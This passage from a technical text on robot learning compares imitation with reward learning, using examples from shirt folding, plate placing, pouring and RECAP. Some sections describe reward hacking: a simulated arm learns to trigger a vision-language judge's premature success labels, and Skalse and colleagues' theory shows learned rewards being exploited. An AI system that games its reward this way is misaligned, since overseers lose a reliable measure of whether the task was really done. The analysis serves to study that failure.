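When the system isn't stable by itself, Zhang and colleagues recommend adding small random disturbances while the expert demonstrates. The recordings then show how the expert corrects deviations, and the expert doesn't have to answer further questions. In two simulated running tasks, this worked about as well as DAgger or better. The experts in those tasks were programs, but a person steering a real arm might find the disturbances hard to work with.

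### What it takes to fold T-shirts by copying

Hugging Face's *Unfolding Robotics* (2026) describes an unusually open test of copying, in which the company used its LeRobot software to train a two-armed robot to fold T-shirts. People recorded 5,688 demonstrations on eight robots, about 131 hours in total, using small 3D-printed arms that cost about €120 each to steer the large ones. The robot had three cameras and no force sensors. The project took more than 5,000 hours of time on GPUs, the chips that train neural networks, and about 1,900 hours of engineering work.

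The team started from π0 and π0.5, two vision-language-action models already trained on other robot tasks, and trained them on all the demonstrations. They then trained the models further on a set of 1,200 demonstrations, made up of the best existing recordings and new ones in which everybody folded the same way. Each policy had ten attempts with shirts laid out flat and ten with crumpled shirts, which it had to spread out first.

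| First training, on all demonstrations | Further training, on the selected set | Flat shirts | Crumpled shirts | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | none | 80% | 0% | 40% |
| π0.5 | none | 40% | 0% | 20% |
| π0.5, relative actions | none | 70% | 0% | 35% |
| π0.5, relative actions, weighting | none | 80% | 0% | 40% |
| π0.5, relative actions | without weighting | 70% | 10% | 40% |
| π0.5, relative actions | with weighting | 100% | 50% | 75% |
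| π0.5, relative actions, weighting | with weighting | 100% | 80% | 90% |

Relative actions describe each movement as an offset from the arm's position at the start of the chunk. Weighting makes steps that made more progress count more in the loss, with progress estimated by SARM, a learned reward.

The table shows that the large improvement needed both the selected data and weighting, a narrower conclusion than Hugging Face's claim that data quality mattered most. Starting from the same policy, further training on the selected set raised the overall success rate from 35% to only 40% without weighting, but to 75% with it. On the full set, weighting had gained just 5 points. Hugging Face didn't test longer training on the full set, so the extra training might explain part of the gain.

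The headline 90% success rate averages results for flat and crumpled shirts, but laundry usually comes crumpled. It is also based on only 20 attempts, 18 of them successful, so the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere between 72% and 98%. The robot tried each shirt twice, so the attempts weren't fully independent. Copying alone doesn't guarantee such results, since the cloned policy that Yang and colleagues started from usually failed at laundry.

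Still, an 80% success rate on crumpled shirts is impressive for such a long task. These folds took 96 seconds on average, or about 2,900 actions. If the robot had made mistakes on 0.1% of them and never recovered, it would have succeeded only 6% of the time. Either it made mistakes much less often or it recovered from most of them.

The team encouraged recovery with a version of DAgger. An operator watched the robot, took over when it failed, demonstrated how to recover and handed back control. The training data also included the robot's own actions before the failure, which the original method would replace with the actions the operator would have chosen, so the linear bound doesn't apply directly. Hugging Face found the corrections very helpful in early experiments but never tested them separately.

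### Deciding which demonstrations to keep

Hugging Face had to decide which shirt folds were worth copying, even though behaviour cloning is supposed to spare the designer from defining a good fold. The team discarded recordings whose last image didn't show a properly folded shirt, and some of unusual length. They then chose the best of the rest by hand, looking for consistent technique and clear progress. They call the definition of a good demonstration an unsolved problem. Duration, for example, is only a rough guide, because a quick fold can include poor grasps and a slow one can be perfect.

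Choosing which recorded folds are neat enough to copy takes the same kind of judgement as a reward for neat folding, but it is easier because people can take their time over the recordings. Mistakes also do less damage. If 5% of the selected folds are sloppy, a robot that copied them perfectly would fold sloppily about 5% of the time, whereas a robot trained by reinforcement learning on the same faulty test might do so every time.

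Strict selection can also leave the data without examples of recovery, like the racing driver's clean laps. A recording in which the person fumbles a sleeve and then frees it looks worse than a smooth fold, so a strict selector throws it out. Hugging Face partly avoided this by adding the operators' corrections to the selected set.

### Whether a copy can exceed its teacher

A common objection to imitation is that the copy can never be better than the person, and for speed this is largely true. Nothing in the loss favours finishing sooner, and people are often slow when they steer a robot. The operators in *Learning Bimanual Manipulation via Action Chunking and Inter-Arm Coordination with Transformers* (2025) moved slowly on purpose, to make the demonstrations more precise. Hugging Face's selected demonstrations lasted 90 seconds on average, and its best robot took 41 seconds for flat shirts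 and 96 for crumpled ones, so it probably worked at roughly the demonstrators' pace. Engineers can play the copied actions back faster, but cloth may then swing or slip in ways that don't appear in the demonstrations. Reinforcement learning can produce a policy that is faster than people steering the robot, as it did with RLT.

A robot that copies people can be more consistent than they are. Suppose people grasp a shirt correctly 80% of the time and their mistakes are scattered over many wrong places. A copy that always chooses the most common grasp will be right every time, though one that chooses at random in the same proportions as the people will repeat their mistakes. A robot that learns only from the best folds can also beat the average demonstrator. Hugging Face's robots folded two to three times faster after training on a selected set of demonstrations, and only then did the average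 quality of their successful folds rise above 3 on a scale of 1 to 5. Even so, the loss does not train the robot to fold better than the best demonstration.

A robot that copies demonstrations is usually worse than its demonstrator at recovering when something goes wrong. The demonstrator may be able to free a caught sleeve easily, but the robot won't learn how if no sleeve gets caught during recording. A person can fill this gap by correcting the robot during its own attempts, but only for failures that happen while someone is there to take over.

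## Inferring a reward from demonstrations

A robot with a reward for well-folded shirts could practise freeing a caught sleeve until it succeeded, even if nobody had demonstrated how. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to recover such a reward from the demonstrations.

### Why many rewards fit the same demonstrations

Demonstrations don't determine a unique reward. A reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour, and infinitely many other rewards also fit the demonstrations. For example, doubling every reward or adding potential-based shaping doesn't change which policy is best.

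Those variations are harmless, since they all lead to the same behaviour. Problems arise when different rewards fit the demonstrations equally well but lead to different behaviour in other situations. Suppose a person always loads plates into a rack that stands 40 cm from the edge of the counter. The recordings fit both a reward for getting the plate into its slot and a reward for letting go of it 40 cm from the edge. If somebody moves the rack, a robot trained on the second reward will drop the plate on the counter. Ruling out that reward takes a few recordings with the rack elsewhere, since even a thousand more with it in the same place would fit both rewards.

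Engineers used to narrow the choice of reward by supplying a list of features, as Abbeel and Ng did for driving. *Guided Cost Learning* (Finn, Levine and Abbeel, 2016) mentions a table-tennis system whose features included the distance from the ball to the opponent's elbow. Having to think of such features brings back much of the work that demonstrations were supposed to save.

### The maximum-entropy model

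In 2008, Ziebart and colleagues proposed judging a candidate reward by how probable it makes the demonstrations. Finn and colleagues write this model with a cost instead of a reward. A trajectory $\tau$ is the full sequence of states and actions in one attempt, and $c(\tau)$ is its total cost. The model assumes that a person produces the trajectory with probability

$$p(\tau) = \frac{1}{Z}\exp(-c(\tau)), \qquad Z = \sum_{\tau'} \exp(-c(\tau'))$$

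where $Z$ adds up the exponentials for every possible trajectory, so that the probabilities sum to 1. (For continuous movements the sum becomes an integral.) A trajectory that costs 1 more than another is about 2.7 times less likely, and one that costs 5 more is about 150 times less likely. The person may therefore make mistakes, but bad ones should be rare. The name comes from a property of this formula: among all the distributions with the same average cost, it has the highest entropy, which means that it is the most spread out and assumes the least about the person.

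Learning then means choosing the cost that makes the $N$ demonstrations as probable as possible. Taking the negative logarithm of their probability and averaging gives the loss

$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c(\tau_i) + \log Z$$

The first term is lowest when the demonstrations are cheap. The $\log Z$ term is lowest when everything else is expensive.

Suppose there are 1,000 trajectories for moving a plate, and all the demonstrations come from the ten that end with the plate in its slot. If every trajectory has a cost of 0, each has a probability of 1 in 1,000 and the loss is $\log 1000 \approx 6.9$. If the ten good ones have a cost of 0 and the other 990 have a cost of 5, $Z$ is $10 + 990e^{-5} \approx 16.7$. Each good trajectory then has a probability of about 6%, and the loss falls to 2.8. A cost of zero everywhere explains the demonstrations poorly because it makes it very unlikely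 that the person would repeatedly choose the same ten trajectories.

Like the Bradley-Terry formula for preference comparisons, this formula uses exponentials of total reward, but it compares each demonstration with everything the robot could have done, not just with one alternative.

If the rack never moves, a cost based on the slot and a cost based on the distance from the edge can still make the demonstrations equally probable under this model, so the loss can't distinguish between them.

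### Plates, almonds and a learned cost

Finn and colleagues wanted a PR2, a research robot with human-sized arms, to place a plate gently into a particular slot of a dish rack. They first wrote a cost function by hand, but the robot learned to move fast and too aggressively, and it cracked a plate during training. The reward was badly designed, but this was a single attempt, and a heavier penalty for speed near the rack might have fixed the problem.

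To learn a cost instead, they had to estimate $Z$. An attempt lasted five seconds, with 20 commands a second to each of seven joints, so a trajectory contains 700 commands. Nobody can add up the costs of all such trajectories. Finn and colleagues estimated $Z$ from $M$ sampled trajectories:

$$L \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c(\tau_i) + \log \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\frac{\exp(-c(\tau_j))}{q(\tau_j)}$$

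Here $q(\tau_j)$ is the probability of drawing trajectory $\tau_j$, and dividing by it stops frequently sampled trajectories from counting too much. Random arm movements make poor samples, because nearly all of them are so expensive that they add almost nothing to $Z$. The useful samples are movements that the current cost rates as cheap, and a policy trained on that cost produces exactly those. Guided cost learning therefore alternates between the cost and the policy:

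1. Fit a simple controller that roughly follows the average demonstration.
2. Run the controller on the robot and add the new attempts to the set of samples.
3. Adjust the cost to reduce the loss. This makes the demonstrations cheaper and the samples more expensive, especially samples that currently look cheap.
4. Adjust the controller to lower the current cost, but only by a limited amount, and return to step 2.

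If the controller finds a low-cost movement that no person would make, the movement joins the samples and its cost rises in the next round. VICE, which Singh and colleagues used for draping cloth, uses the robot's own attempts in much the same way. Many earlier methods had to find the best policy for every candidate cost function before they could improve that function, which is impractical on a real arm.

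The cost itself had the form

$$c(x,u) = \lVert A\,y(x) + b \rVert^2 + w_u \lVert u \rVert^2$$

where $x$ is the state, $u$ is the list of motor torques and $y$ is the output of a neural network. Training sets $A$, $b$ and the network. The weight on torque, $w_u$, stayed fixed, so one trade-off remained the designers' choice.

A neural network can explain a few dozen demonstrations in many ways, so Finn and colleagues added two regularisers, penalties that favour simpler costs. One of them discourages sudden changes in the cost over an attempt:

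$$g_{\text{lcr}} = \sum_t \big[(c_{t+1}-c_t)-(c_t-c_{t-1})\big]^2$$

This penalty is 0 if the cost over four steps goes 10, 8, 6, 4, and 72 if it goes 10, 9, 2, 1. A cost that falls steadily gives the robot some guidance wherever it is, as a good shaped reward does. In a simulated test, the robot never inserted a peg into a hole without this penalty.

The other regulariser is for tasks that consist of reaching a goal. It encourages the cost to fall as a demonstration proceeds:

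$$g_{\text{mono}} = \sum_t \big[\max(0,\; c_t - c_{t-1} - 1)\big]^2$$

The penalty applies whenever the cost rises by more than 1 from one step to the next. It improved results in three of four simulated comparisons. It also adds information the demonstrations don't contain, namely that later moments are better than earlier ones.

In the pouring task, the robot had to tip almonds from one cup into another. It could locate the target cup only through features that a separate network extracted from camera images. People demonstrated the tasks by guiding the arm. The paper's main text gives 25 to 30 demonstrations per task, but its appendix gives 20 for the plates and 30 for the almonds. The table compares guided cost learning with an older method that draws its samples from a fixed distribution.

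| Task and type of cost | Older method | Guided cost learning | New policy trained on the finished cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plate, neural network | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Almonds, neural network | 10% | 84.7% | 34% |
| Almonds, affine | 0% | 0% | not tested |

For almonds, the percentages are the share of 15 almonds that landed in the target cup, averaged over two cup positions. An average of 84.7% means that about 13 almonds landed in the cup, not that 85% of pours were perfect.

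The affine cost replaces the network's output $y$ with the raw measurements. This cost is shaped like a single bowl, lowest around one preferred combination of measurements. It describes pouring poorly, because the cup should stay upright on the way and tip over at the end.

### What the robot still had to risk

With guided cost learning, the designer didn't have to write most of the cost, but the robot still had to practise. It made 90 attempts with the plate, and 75 and 130 attempts for the two positions of the cup. Each case took less than 11 minutes of movement, which is little for reinforcement learning. However, the robot was handling a real plate while it was still learning the cost. Starting near the average demonstration and changing the controller slowly made violent movements less likely, but neither sets a limit on force, so a designer worried about breakages still needs one of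 the safety methods.

Abbeel and Ng hoped that a learned reward would transfer to new situations. The last column of the table shows what happened when Finn and colleagues used the finished cost to train new policies for new positions of the plate or cup. The new policies succeeded every time with the plate cost, but with the pouring cost only 34% of almonds reached the cup.

The inputs probably explain much of this difference. For the plate, the designers gave the cost the gripper's position relative to the target slot, so the same cost applied wherever the slot was. For the almonds, the network had to learn from a few dozen recordings that the cup's position in the image mattered, and how. The plate result is therefore stronger evidence of a good choice of coordinates than of success in inferring a person's intention.

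Guided cost learning did better, reaching 84.7%, when it continued to adjust the cost while practising with the cup in its new position. Finn and colleagues conclude that, for complex skills, the learned costs tend to explain the demonstrations only locally, and they suggest keeping the policy and discarding the cost. This is sensible if the aim is to pour almonds, but it gives up the reusable definition of the task, which was supposed to be the reason for learning a reward.

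### Demonstrations with mistakes in them

The maximum-entropy model treats mistakes as rare and random. Cloth is so hard to handle that people make many mistakes, some of them repeatedly. *Goal-Aware Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning from Imperfect Demonstration for Robotic Cloth Manipulation* (Tsurumine and Matsubara, 2022) addresses this problem in generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), where a network called a discriminator estimates the probability $D$ that a step came from a demonstration and not from the robot. The robot's reward is $-\log(1-D)$, which is higher when its behaviour is more like the person's. If the person often fumbles a fold, the robot also earns reward for fumbling.

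Tsurumine and Matsubara asked people to mark which states in the demonstrations had reached the goal, then trained another discriminator to recognise those states. The reward became

$$r = -\log(1-D_{\text{demo}}) - \log(1-D_{\text{goal}})$$

A half-finished fold with $D_{\text{demo}} = 0.8$ and $D_{\text{goal}} = 0.1$ gets a reward of about 1.7, whereas a finished one with 0.8 on both gets 3.2. With this reward, a two-armed humanoid learned to turn over a handkerchief and to fold a shirt and a pair of shorts, choosing from a fixed set of actions such as folding along a particular line. The labels took little effort, but they rely on a person's judgement of what a finished fold is, which the method was meant to infer.

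GAIL's reward is also hard to reuse. If the robot eventually behaves exactly like the person, the best possible discriminator outputs 0.5 everywhere, so every state gets the same reward and only the policy is useful.

### Scoring progress from video

Finn and colleagues tried to learn a cost directly from camera pixels and failed, because too many costs fitted the demonstrations. Several later methods narrow the problem with the assumption behind $g_{\text{mono}}$, that a successful demonstration makes progress from start to finish. A network can then learn to estimate how far along the task an image is, and that estimate can serve as the reward.

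Wu, Lian and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Dense Rewards for Contact-Rich Manipulation Tasks*, did this for fitting a peg into a hole and a USB plug into a socket. They collected training images by starting with the peg already in the hole and working backwards with random movements near a single demonstration. From these images and force readings, a network learned to estimate the distance to the goal. The reward was the share of the original distance that the robot had covered. Policies trained with this reward performed better and learned faster than those trained with the other rewards tested. The method is only for tasks in which progress never has to reverse. Its way of collecting images would also be poorly suited to folding shirts, because random movements from a folded shirt would mostly produce crumpled shirts rather than partly folded ones.

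The easiest label for progress is elapsed time, with 0 for the first frame of a demonstration and 1 for the last. *SARM* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2025) found that this fails for T-shirts, because flattening may take one person a few seconds and another a minute. The same fully flattened shirt could therefore be labeled anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8.

SARM replaces elapsed time with stages. People watched the videos and marked where each stage began and ended. Chen and colleagues then calculated the average share of a demonstration that each stage took:

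| Stage | Average share of time | Progress at the end of the stage |
|---|---|---|
| Take the shirt from the pile | 5% | 0.05 |
| Move it to the centre | 5% | 0.10 |
| Flatten it | 25% | 0.35 |
| Fold it | 55% | 0.90 |
| Put it in the corner | 10% | 1.00 |

A frame's label is the progress at the start of its stage plus the completed fraction of the progress assigned to that stage. Halfway through folding, for example, the label is $0.35 + 0.5 \times 0.55 = 0.625$. A frame showing a flattened shirt ready to fold now has a label of 0.35, however long the flattening took.

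One network learns to recognise the stage from recent video frames, and another estimates progress within it. Since the labelled demonstrations contain few setbacks, Chen and colleagues also trained the networks on clips that end with a stretch of video played backwards. They tested SARM on 36 robot attempts, split equally among successes, partial successes and failures. It classified 35 correctly, compared with 30 when trained without the reversed video. ReWiND, an earlier reward model that uses elapsed time, classified 27 correctly.

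### Using progress to weight imitation

Chen and colleagues used SARM mainly to improve copying. For each chunk of 25 recorded actions, they calculated the change in estimated progress $\phi$,

$$\hat r_i = \phi(o_{t+25}) - \phi(o_t)$$

and turned it into a weight $w_i$. A gain of more than 0.01 has a weight of 1, a loss of progress has a weight of 0, and small gains fall in between. The policy then minimises the weighted average of the usual imitation errors $\ell_i$:

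$$L = \frac{\sum_i w_i\,\ell_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

At 30 frames a second, a gain of 0.01 per chunk means finishing the whole job in about a minute and a half. An advantage of weighting chunks over selecting whole recordings is that a recovery can get full weight even if the fumbling before it gets little.

All the policies in the experiment started from π0 and used demonstrations from the same 200-hour collection. Each had 12 attempts at each task.

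| Training | Flat shirt | Crumpled shirt |
|---|---|---|
| Plain cloning, all 200 hours | 1 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Plain cloning, only demonstrations under two minutes (20 hours) | 7 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Weighted by ReWiND, all 200 hours | 6 of 12 | 3 of 12 |
| Weighted by SARM, all 200 hours | 10 of 12 | 8 of 12 |

Eight successes against none with crumpled shirts is unlikely to be luck, even with only 12 attempts, but the difference between SARM and ReWiND could be luck. One failed attempt provides some other evidence that ReWiND is less reliable. The robot had nearly finished folding, but then crumpled the shirt and put it in the corner anyway. ReWiND gave this fake finish a high score, while SARM did not.

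Weighting by SARM helped Hugging Face's shirt-folding robots much less when they were trained on the full set of demonstrations than when they were trained on a selected set, so the benefit evidently depends on the demonstrations used.

A faulty score does limited harm here, because the robot is never trained to maximise it. At worst, the score gives too much weight to the wrong parts of the demonstrations. Chen and colleagues also tried SARM as a reward for reinforcement learning, but only on a simulated cube-lifting task.

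### One demonstration as a measuring tape

*RARM* (Yang, Wang et al., 2026) used estimated progress as the reward for a real robot folding clothes, with a single demonstration as the reference. The method needs no stage labels. It relies on a network $g$ that compares two five-frame video clips. The network learned from ordinary videos to match clips from the same short stretch, and not to match clips that came from different stretches or different videos, or that were played backwards. The reversed clips teach it to distinguish opening a drawer from closing it, for example.

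During practice, the network compares the robot's latest clip $c_t$ with every clip $r_j$ in the demonstration. Each $r_j$ has a progress value $\pi_j$ between 0 and 1, according to when it occurs. If $j^*$ is the best match, the progress estimate is

$$p_t = \begin{cases}\pi_{j^*} & \text{if } g(c_t, r_{j^*}) \ge \delta_{j^*} \text{ and } \pi_{j^*} > p_{t-1}\\ p_{t-1} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

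and the robot earns 1 whenever $p_t$ rises and 0 otherwise. The threshold $\delta_{j^*}$ is a test of confidence. A crumpled shirt that looks only vaguely like part of the demonstration earns nothing.

This reward is given only for new progress, so a robot can't keep collecting it by moving its gripper back and forth. But a robot that folds a shirt nicely and then ruins it keeps the reward for folding. The reward also depends on how often progress rises, not by how much, so a shortcut that skips half of the demonstration could earn less than the longer route.

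Yang and colleagues started from π0 and had the robot make 90 practice attempts with each of three rewards. Reinforcement learning adjusted only the random noise from which π0 generates its actions, which kept the robot close to behaviour it had already learned. They then tested each policy 30 times.

| Task | Before practice | Success or failure only | Robometer | RARM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open a drawer | 10 | 23 | 20 | 29 |
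| Take an eraser out of a box | 5 | 20 | 20 | 25 |
| Hand an object from one arm to the other | 2 | 14 | 5 | 23 |
| Fold clothes | 2 | 7 | 9 | 25 |

For folding, the starting policy almost never finished a fold, so the sparse reward gave the robot little to learn from. RARM rewarded partial folds, but progress was still slow, and after 30 attempts the robot had improved only from 2 successes to 4. On the handover, the robot did far worse after practising with Robometer than after practising with a plain success signal, which is a reason for caution about learned rewards in general.

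The gap between RARM and the other reward models may come from how they score failures. Yang and colleagues compared a successful fold with a failed one, giving each attempt a point whenever a model's progress estimate reached a new high. The failed fold earned 82% to 97% as many points as the successful one with four other models, including Robometer, but only 50% with RARM. Without the confidence test, RARM gave the failure almost twice as many points as the success. This is only one pair of attempts, but it shows how much RARM depends on withholding reward when the match is poor.

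The single demonstration supplied the reward but not the skill, since π0 had already learned from many robot demonstrations. Yang and colleagues also expect trouble with tasks that repeat a movement, because similar images then show different amounts of progress. They expect trouble, too, with details that a camera can't show, such as the firmness of a grasp.

### Using demonstrations to correct a judge

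A vision-language model can judge success from a video and a written instruction without demonstrations, but training a robot on those judgments can fail. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated arm to fit a nut over a peg, with such a model as the only source of reward. The reward rose steadily during training, but the arm never completed the task. The model had been labeling attempts successful too early, and the policy learned to produce whatever triggered that label.

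Their remedy, Demo2Reward, uses between three and ten demonstrations to improve the instruction. Cutting each demonstration off at every possible moment gives a large set of clips, and a person's labels show which of them end in success. A second model looks at the judge's errors on these clips and rewrites the instruction. If the new wording scores better it replaces the old one, and the process repeats 100 times. The score is

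$$\text{true negative rate} + 0.01 \times \text{true positive rate}$$

With this weighting, lowering the false-alarm rate by one percentage point raises the score as much as recognising every success instead of none. A judge that always answers "no" therefore scores 1.00 out of a possible 1.01, and the search can get stuck there. Gumbsch and colleagues run the search several times from different starting points and keep the best result.

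In a task with a can, the judge passed 26.1% of the unfinished clips and all of the finished ones under the original instruction. Under the new instruction, it passed none of the unfinished clips and 68.8% of the finished ones. If these errors were random, the change would have made the reward slightly less informative, shrinking the measured gap between two policies from 74% of its true size to 69% by the formula for a fallible judge. Yet policies trained with the new instruction did much better. The original errors were concentrated in particular unfinished states, such as a can in mid-air, and a policy can learn to reach those states.

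When a real robot arm had to put a lid on a pot, Demo2Reward led to about the same success rate as a hand-written test. After around 100 attempts, the success rate with Demo2Reward was 20% higher than with the original instruction.

Demo2Reward infers less from the demonstrations than guided cost learning does. The goal comes from the written instruction and the labels, and the demonstrations show where the judge misreads the scene. One improved instruction called a blue stick red, apparently because that matched how the model perceived it next to the gripper. Such a reward may work well with one camera and one stick, but it doesn't describe what the person wanted. Gumbsch and colleagues warn that it could fail if the visual conditions change. The false alarm rate of zero is also limited evidence of reliability, because the clips show only unfinished successes and none of the strange failures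 that a robot might discover.

### Whether an inferred reward captures the intention

Inferred rewards are meant to carry a person's intention into new situations, but so far they have done so only in part. A plate cost worked for new slots when the designers supplied the right coordinates, while a pouring cost mostly failed for new cup positions. RARM's reward helped robots cope with disturbances, though less well as the disturbances grew. In simulation, the trained policies succeeded in 96% of attempts without interference, 79% when someone displaced the arm by 10 cm during the attempt, and 48% at 20 cm. Policies trained with the other rewards in the comparison did worse.

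*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gives a theoretical reason to be cautious about inferred rewards. It calls two rewards hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders, so that switching policies can raise one reward while lowering the other. Suppose a person wants a robot to clean the attic, the bedroom and the kitchen, and cares equally about all three. If the inferred reward covers only the attic, it ranks a robot that cleans only the attic above one that cleans the other two rooms, although the person would prefer the second.

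Skalse and colleagues prove that almost every imperfect reward has this problem once policies may include chance. Suppose an inferred reward and the true one both score the same best policy 1 and the same worst policy 0, but a third policy scores 0.6 under the inferred reward and 0.5 under the true one. A robot that follows the best policy 55% of the time and the worst policy otherwise scores 0.55 under both. The inferred reward therefore ranks the third policy above this mixture, while the true reward ranks it below. Such a mixture exists whenever the two rewards score any policy differently. The only exceptions are rewards that rank all policies in the same order as the true reward and rewards that give every policy the same score, which makes them useless for training.

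"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" concludes that learned rewards, including those from inverse reinforcement learning, are perhaps best seen as "auxiliaries to policy learning" and not as specifications to optimise. It adds that its strict definition of hacking weakens this conclusion. Under that definition, a learned reward is hackable if it ranks any two policies in the opposite order to the true reward. Training may never move from the better policy to the worse one, particularly if it is short.

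The robot experiments fit this view fairly well. SARM's score weights human actions, which leaves little to exploit. RARM's reward guided 90 attempts by a policy that could not move far from what it had already learned. Finn and colleagues got their best pouring results by using the cost as a temporary aid in training the policy. When a policy was free to optimize a learned reward for longer, as in the nut and peg tasks, it found the reward's errors.

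Limiting the training only partly solves the problem, because the right limit is hard to know. Skalse and colleagues point to earlier experiments in which the true reward rose along with the learned or hand-written one, then suddenly collapsed while the other kept rising. The collapse doesn't show up in the reward being optimised, so someone has to measure success separately to notice it. If the task is folding a shirt, they usually have to look at the shirt.

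## Choosing between imitation and reward learning, and combining them

A person who inspects every folded shirt can also mark it as a success or a failure, and those marks are a reward. The robot can practise against that reward, or it can simply copy good folds. Which is better depends on four questions about the task:

- Can a person or a sensor recognise success?
- Can a person do the task through the robot?
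- What does a failed attempt cost?
- Does the robot have to outdo its teacher, or work where nobody has demonstrated?

If nobody can recognise success, the robot has no reward to learn from, and imitation is the only choice. But someone who can't define a neat fold can still recognise one. Marking 600 attempts as neat or not would take that person 50 minutes at five seconds each, while the robot would need 20 hours to make the attempts at two minutes each.

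A person demonstrating how to fold a shirt has to do it through the robot's grippers, which takes more than being able to fold one by hand. Many tasks are much harder by remote control, and a few, such as running on four legs, are practically impossible. Without demonstrations, the designer needs a reward and some other way to get the robot to its first successes.

Failed attempts take up people's time even when nothing breaks. If half of 600 attempts fail and each failure takes someone two minutes to clean up, the cleanup takes ten hours. Imitation learning avoids nearly all of this work during training.

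A robot that has to be faster or more reliable than its teacher needs a reward. If the robot has to work in new places, more varied demonstrations may be enough. A reward helps with that only if a person or an automated system can use it to score the robot's attempts there.

| Task | Recognising success | Demonstrating | Cost of a failure | Beating the teacher | Sensible choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
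| Folding T-shirts | Easy for a person, hard for a sensor | Possible but slow | A crumpled shirt | Useful in a laundry | Copy, then practise with a person's marks |
| Pouring hot liquid | Easy with a scale | Easy | Possibly a scald | Rarely needed | Copy, and practise only with cold water |
| Plugging in a cable | Easy | Possible but slow | Small, with a force limit | Useful for speed and precision | Copy, then practise on the real robot |
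| Walking on four legs | Easy in a simulator | Practically impossible | None in a simulator | No teacher to beat | Practise in simulation with a hand-written reward |

### Shirts, hot drinks, cables and legs

For folding T-shirts, the choice between imitation and reward learning depends on who owns the robot. Hugging Face's robot folded 80% of crumpled shirts by copying people, which may be enough for a household that doesn't mind refolding the rest. A commercial laundry also needs speed, which copying doesn't improve. If its robots practise more than its staff can watch, a reward learned from demonstrations can replace most of the marks staff would give, as RARM's did for 90 attempts, but someone still has to inspect the shirts regularly.

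Imitation is the better starting point for pouring hot liquid because one bad attempt can scald someone, even though a kitchen scale can score every pour. Pouring is also easy to demonstrate, and a household gains little from a robot that pours faster than a person. If the robot isn't accurate enough after imitation, it can practise with cold water over a tray, since hot and cold water pour in much the same way, though thick soup would need separate practice. The trained robot still needs limits on its speed and on how close to a person it may pour.

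Plugging in a cable is much better suited to reinforcement learning on a real robot. A computer can detect the connection, an attempt takes seconds, and a force limit protects the pins. Imitation also handles the last millimetre of alignment poorly, because an error that small barely changes the imitation loss but can keep the plug from going in.

Nobody can move all the joints of a four-legged robot by hand in the rhythm of a gait, so practising in simulation with a hand-written reward is the better choice for walking. Demonstrations become useful again if a humanoid has to walk like a person, because recordings of people contain details of a natural gait that the humanoid benchmark's reward missed.

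### How RECAP combines copying and practice

For shirts and cables, then, the sensible plan is for the robot to copy demonstrations first and practise afterwards. RECAP, short for "RL with Experience and Corrections via Advantage-conditioned Policies", where RL is reinforcement learning, does this for long household and factory jobs. Physical Intelligence, the robotics company that developed RECAP, announced it in *π\*0.6* (2025), and Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2026) describe it in full in a paper also called *π\*0.6*.

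The reward at step $t$ is

$$r_t = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{at the end of a successful attempt}\\ -C_{\text{fail}} & \text{at the end of a failed attempt}\\ -1 & \text{at every other step} \end{cases}$$

ALOE used this form of reward for T-shirts, without the list of faults. The −1 is the same whatever the robot does, so it gives no guidance during an attempt and only makes a quick success score higher than a slow one. The useful information comes at the end, when a person marks the attempt, so the reward is sparse in practice and the designer doesn't have to measure corners or wrinkles.

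If success is certain, the value $V$ of an observation is minus the number of steps left. Amin and colleagues train the value function on recorded attempts, where the outcome and the time remaining are known for every frame. The function predicts a probability for each of 201 possible values instead of a single number, so it can represent uncertainty about how long a crumpled shirt will take.

The advantage of a stretch of $N$ steps compares what happened with what the value function expected:

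$$A = \sum_{k=t}^{t+N-1} r_k + V(o_{t+N}) - V(o_t)$$

Suppose the robot works for 50 steps, and the estimated number of steps left falls from 1,500 to 1,400. The advantage is $-50 - 1400 + 1500 = 50$, because the robot made 100 steps' worth of progress in 50. In one laundry recording, an arm swung up and crumpled a shirt the robot had already folded. If such an accident raised the estimate from 500 to 1,500 in 50 steps, the advantage would be $-50 - 1500 + 500 = -1050$.

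The value function can thus trace a failure to its cause. In an example from Physical Intelligence, a robot picks up an espresso machine's portafilter (the metal coffee basket with a handle) at the wrong angle and later can't insert it. An accurate value function drops at the bad grasp, well before the failed insertion.

RECAP then reduces each advantage to a label, positive if it exceeds a threshold and negative otherwise. The policy learns to reproduce all the recorded actions, including the bad ones, with the label as an extra input. When the robot works on its own, the software always sets the label to positive. Ideally, the policy then chooses action $a$ with probability

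$$\pi(a \mid o, \text{positive}) = \pi(a \mid o)\,\frac{P(\text{positive} \mid o, a)}{P(\text{positive} \mid o)}$$

where $\pi(a \mid o)$ is how often the action occurs in the data. Suppose 30% of recorded grasps are at a shirt's collar and 70% at its hem, and that 90% of the collar grasps but only 20% of the hem grasps have a positive label. The policy then chooses the collar with probability

$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.9}{0.3 \times 0.9 + 0.7 \times 0.2} \approx 0.66$$

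so good grasps become more than twice as common. A grasp that never occurs in the data keeps a probability of zero in this formula, however good it might be.

The full method has four steps:

1. Train the value function and then the policy on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many tasks and robots.
2. Train the policy on demonstrations of the target task, with every action labelled positive. This is ordinary imitation.
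3. Let the robot attempt the task while a person marks each outcome. In some attempts, an operator also takes over to correct mistakes.
4. Retrain the value function on all the data for the task, relabel the actions, retrain the policy, and return to step 3.

Each retraining starts from the step 1 model, because continuing from the latest version could let errors build up over several rounds. Corrections always count as positive, whatever advantage the value function would assign them.

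### What practice added

Amin and colleagues tested RECAP on laundry, cardboard boxes and espresso drinks. They compared the final policy with the same model after imitation on hand-picked demonstrations. Practice roughly halved the failure rate, and it more than doubled the number of successes per hour on diverse laundry and espresso. The final policy succeeded more than 90% of the time on every task except diverse laundry.

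Much of the benefit of practice was speed. With T-shirts and shorts, the copied policy already succeeded almost as often as the final one, but practice still raised throughput considerably. In a separate test with T-shirts, two rounds of 300 attempts without corrections raised throughput by 50%. With boxes, throughput dropped after the first round and then doubled in the second.

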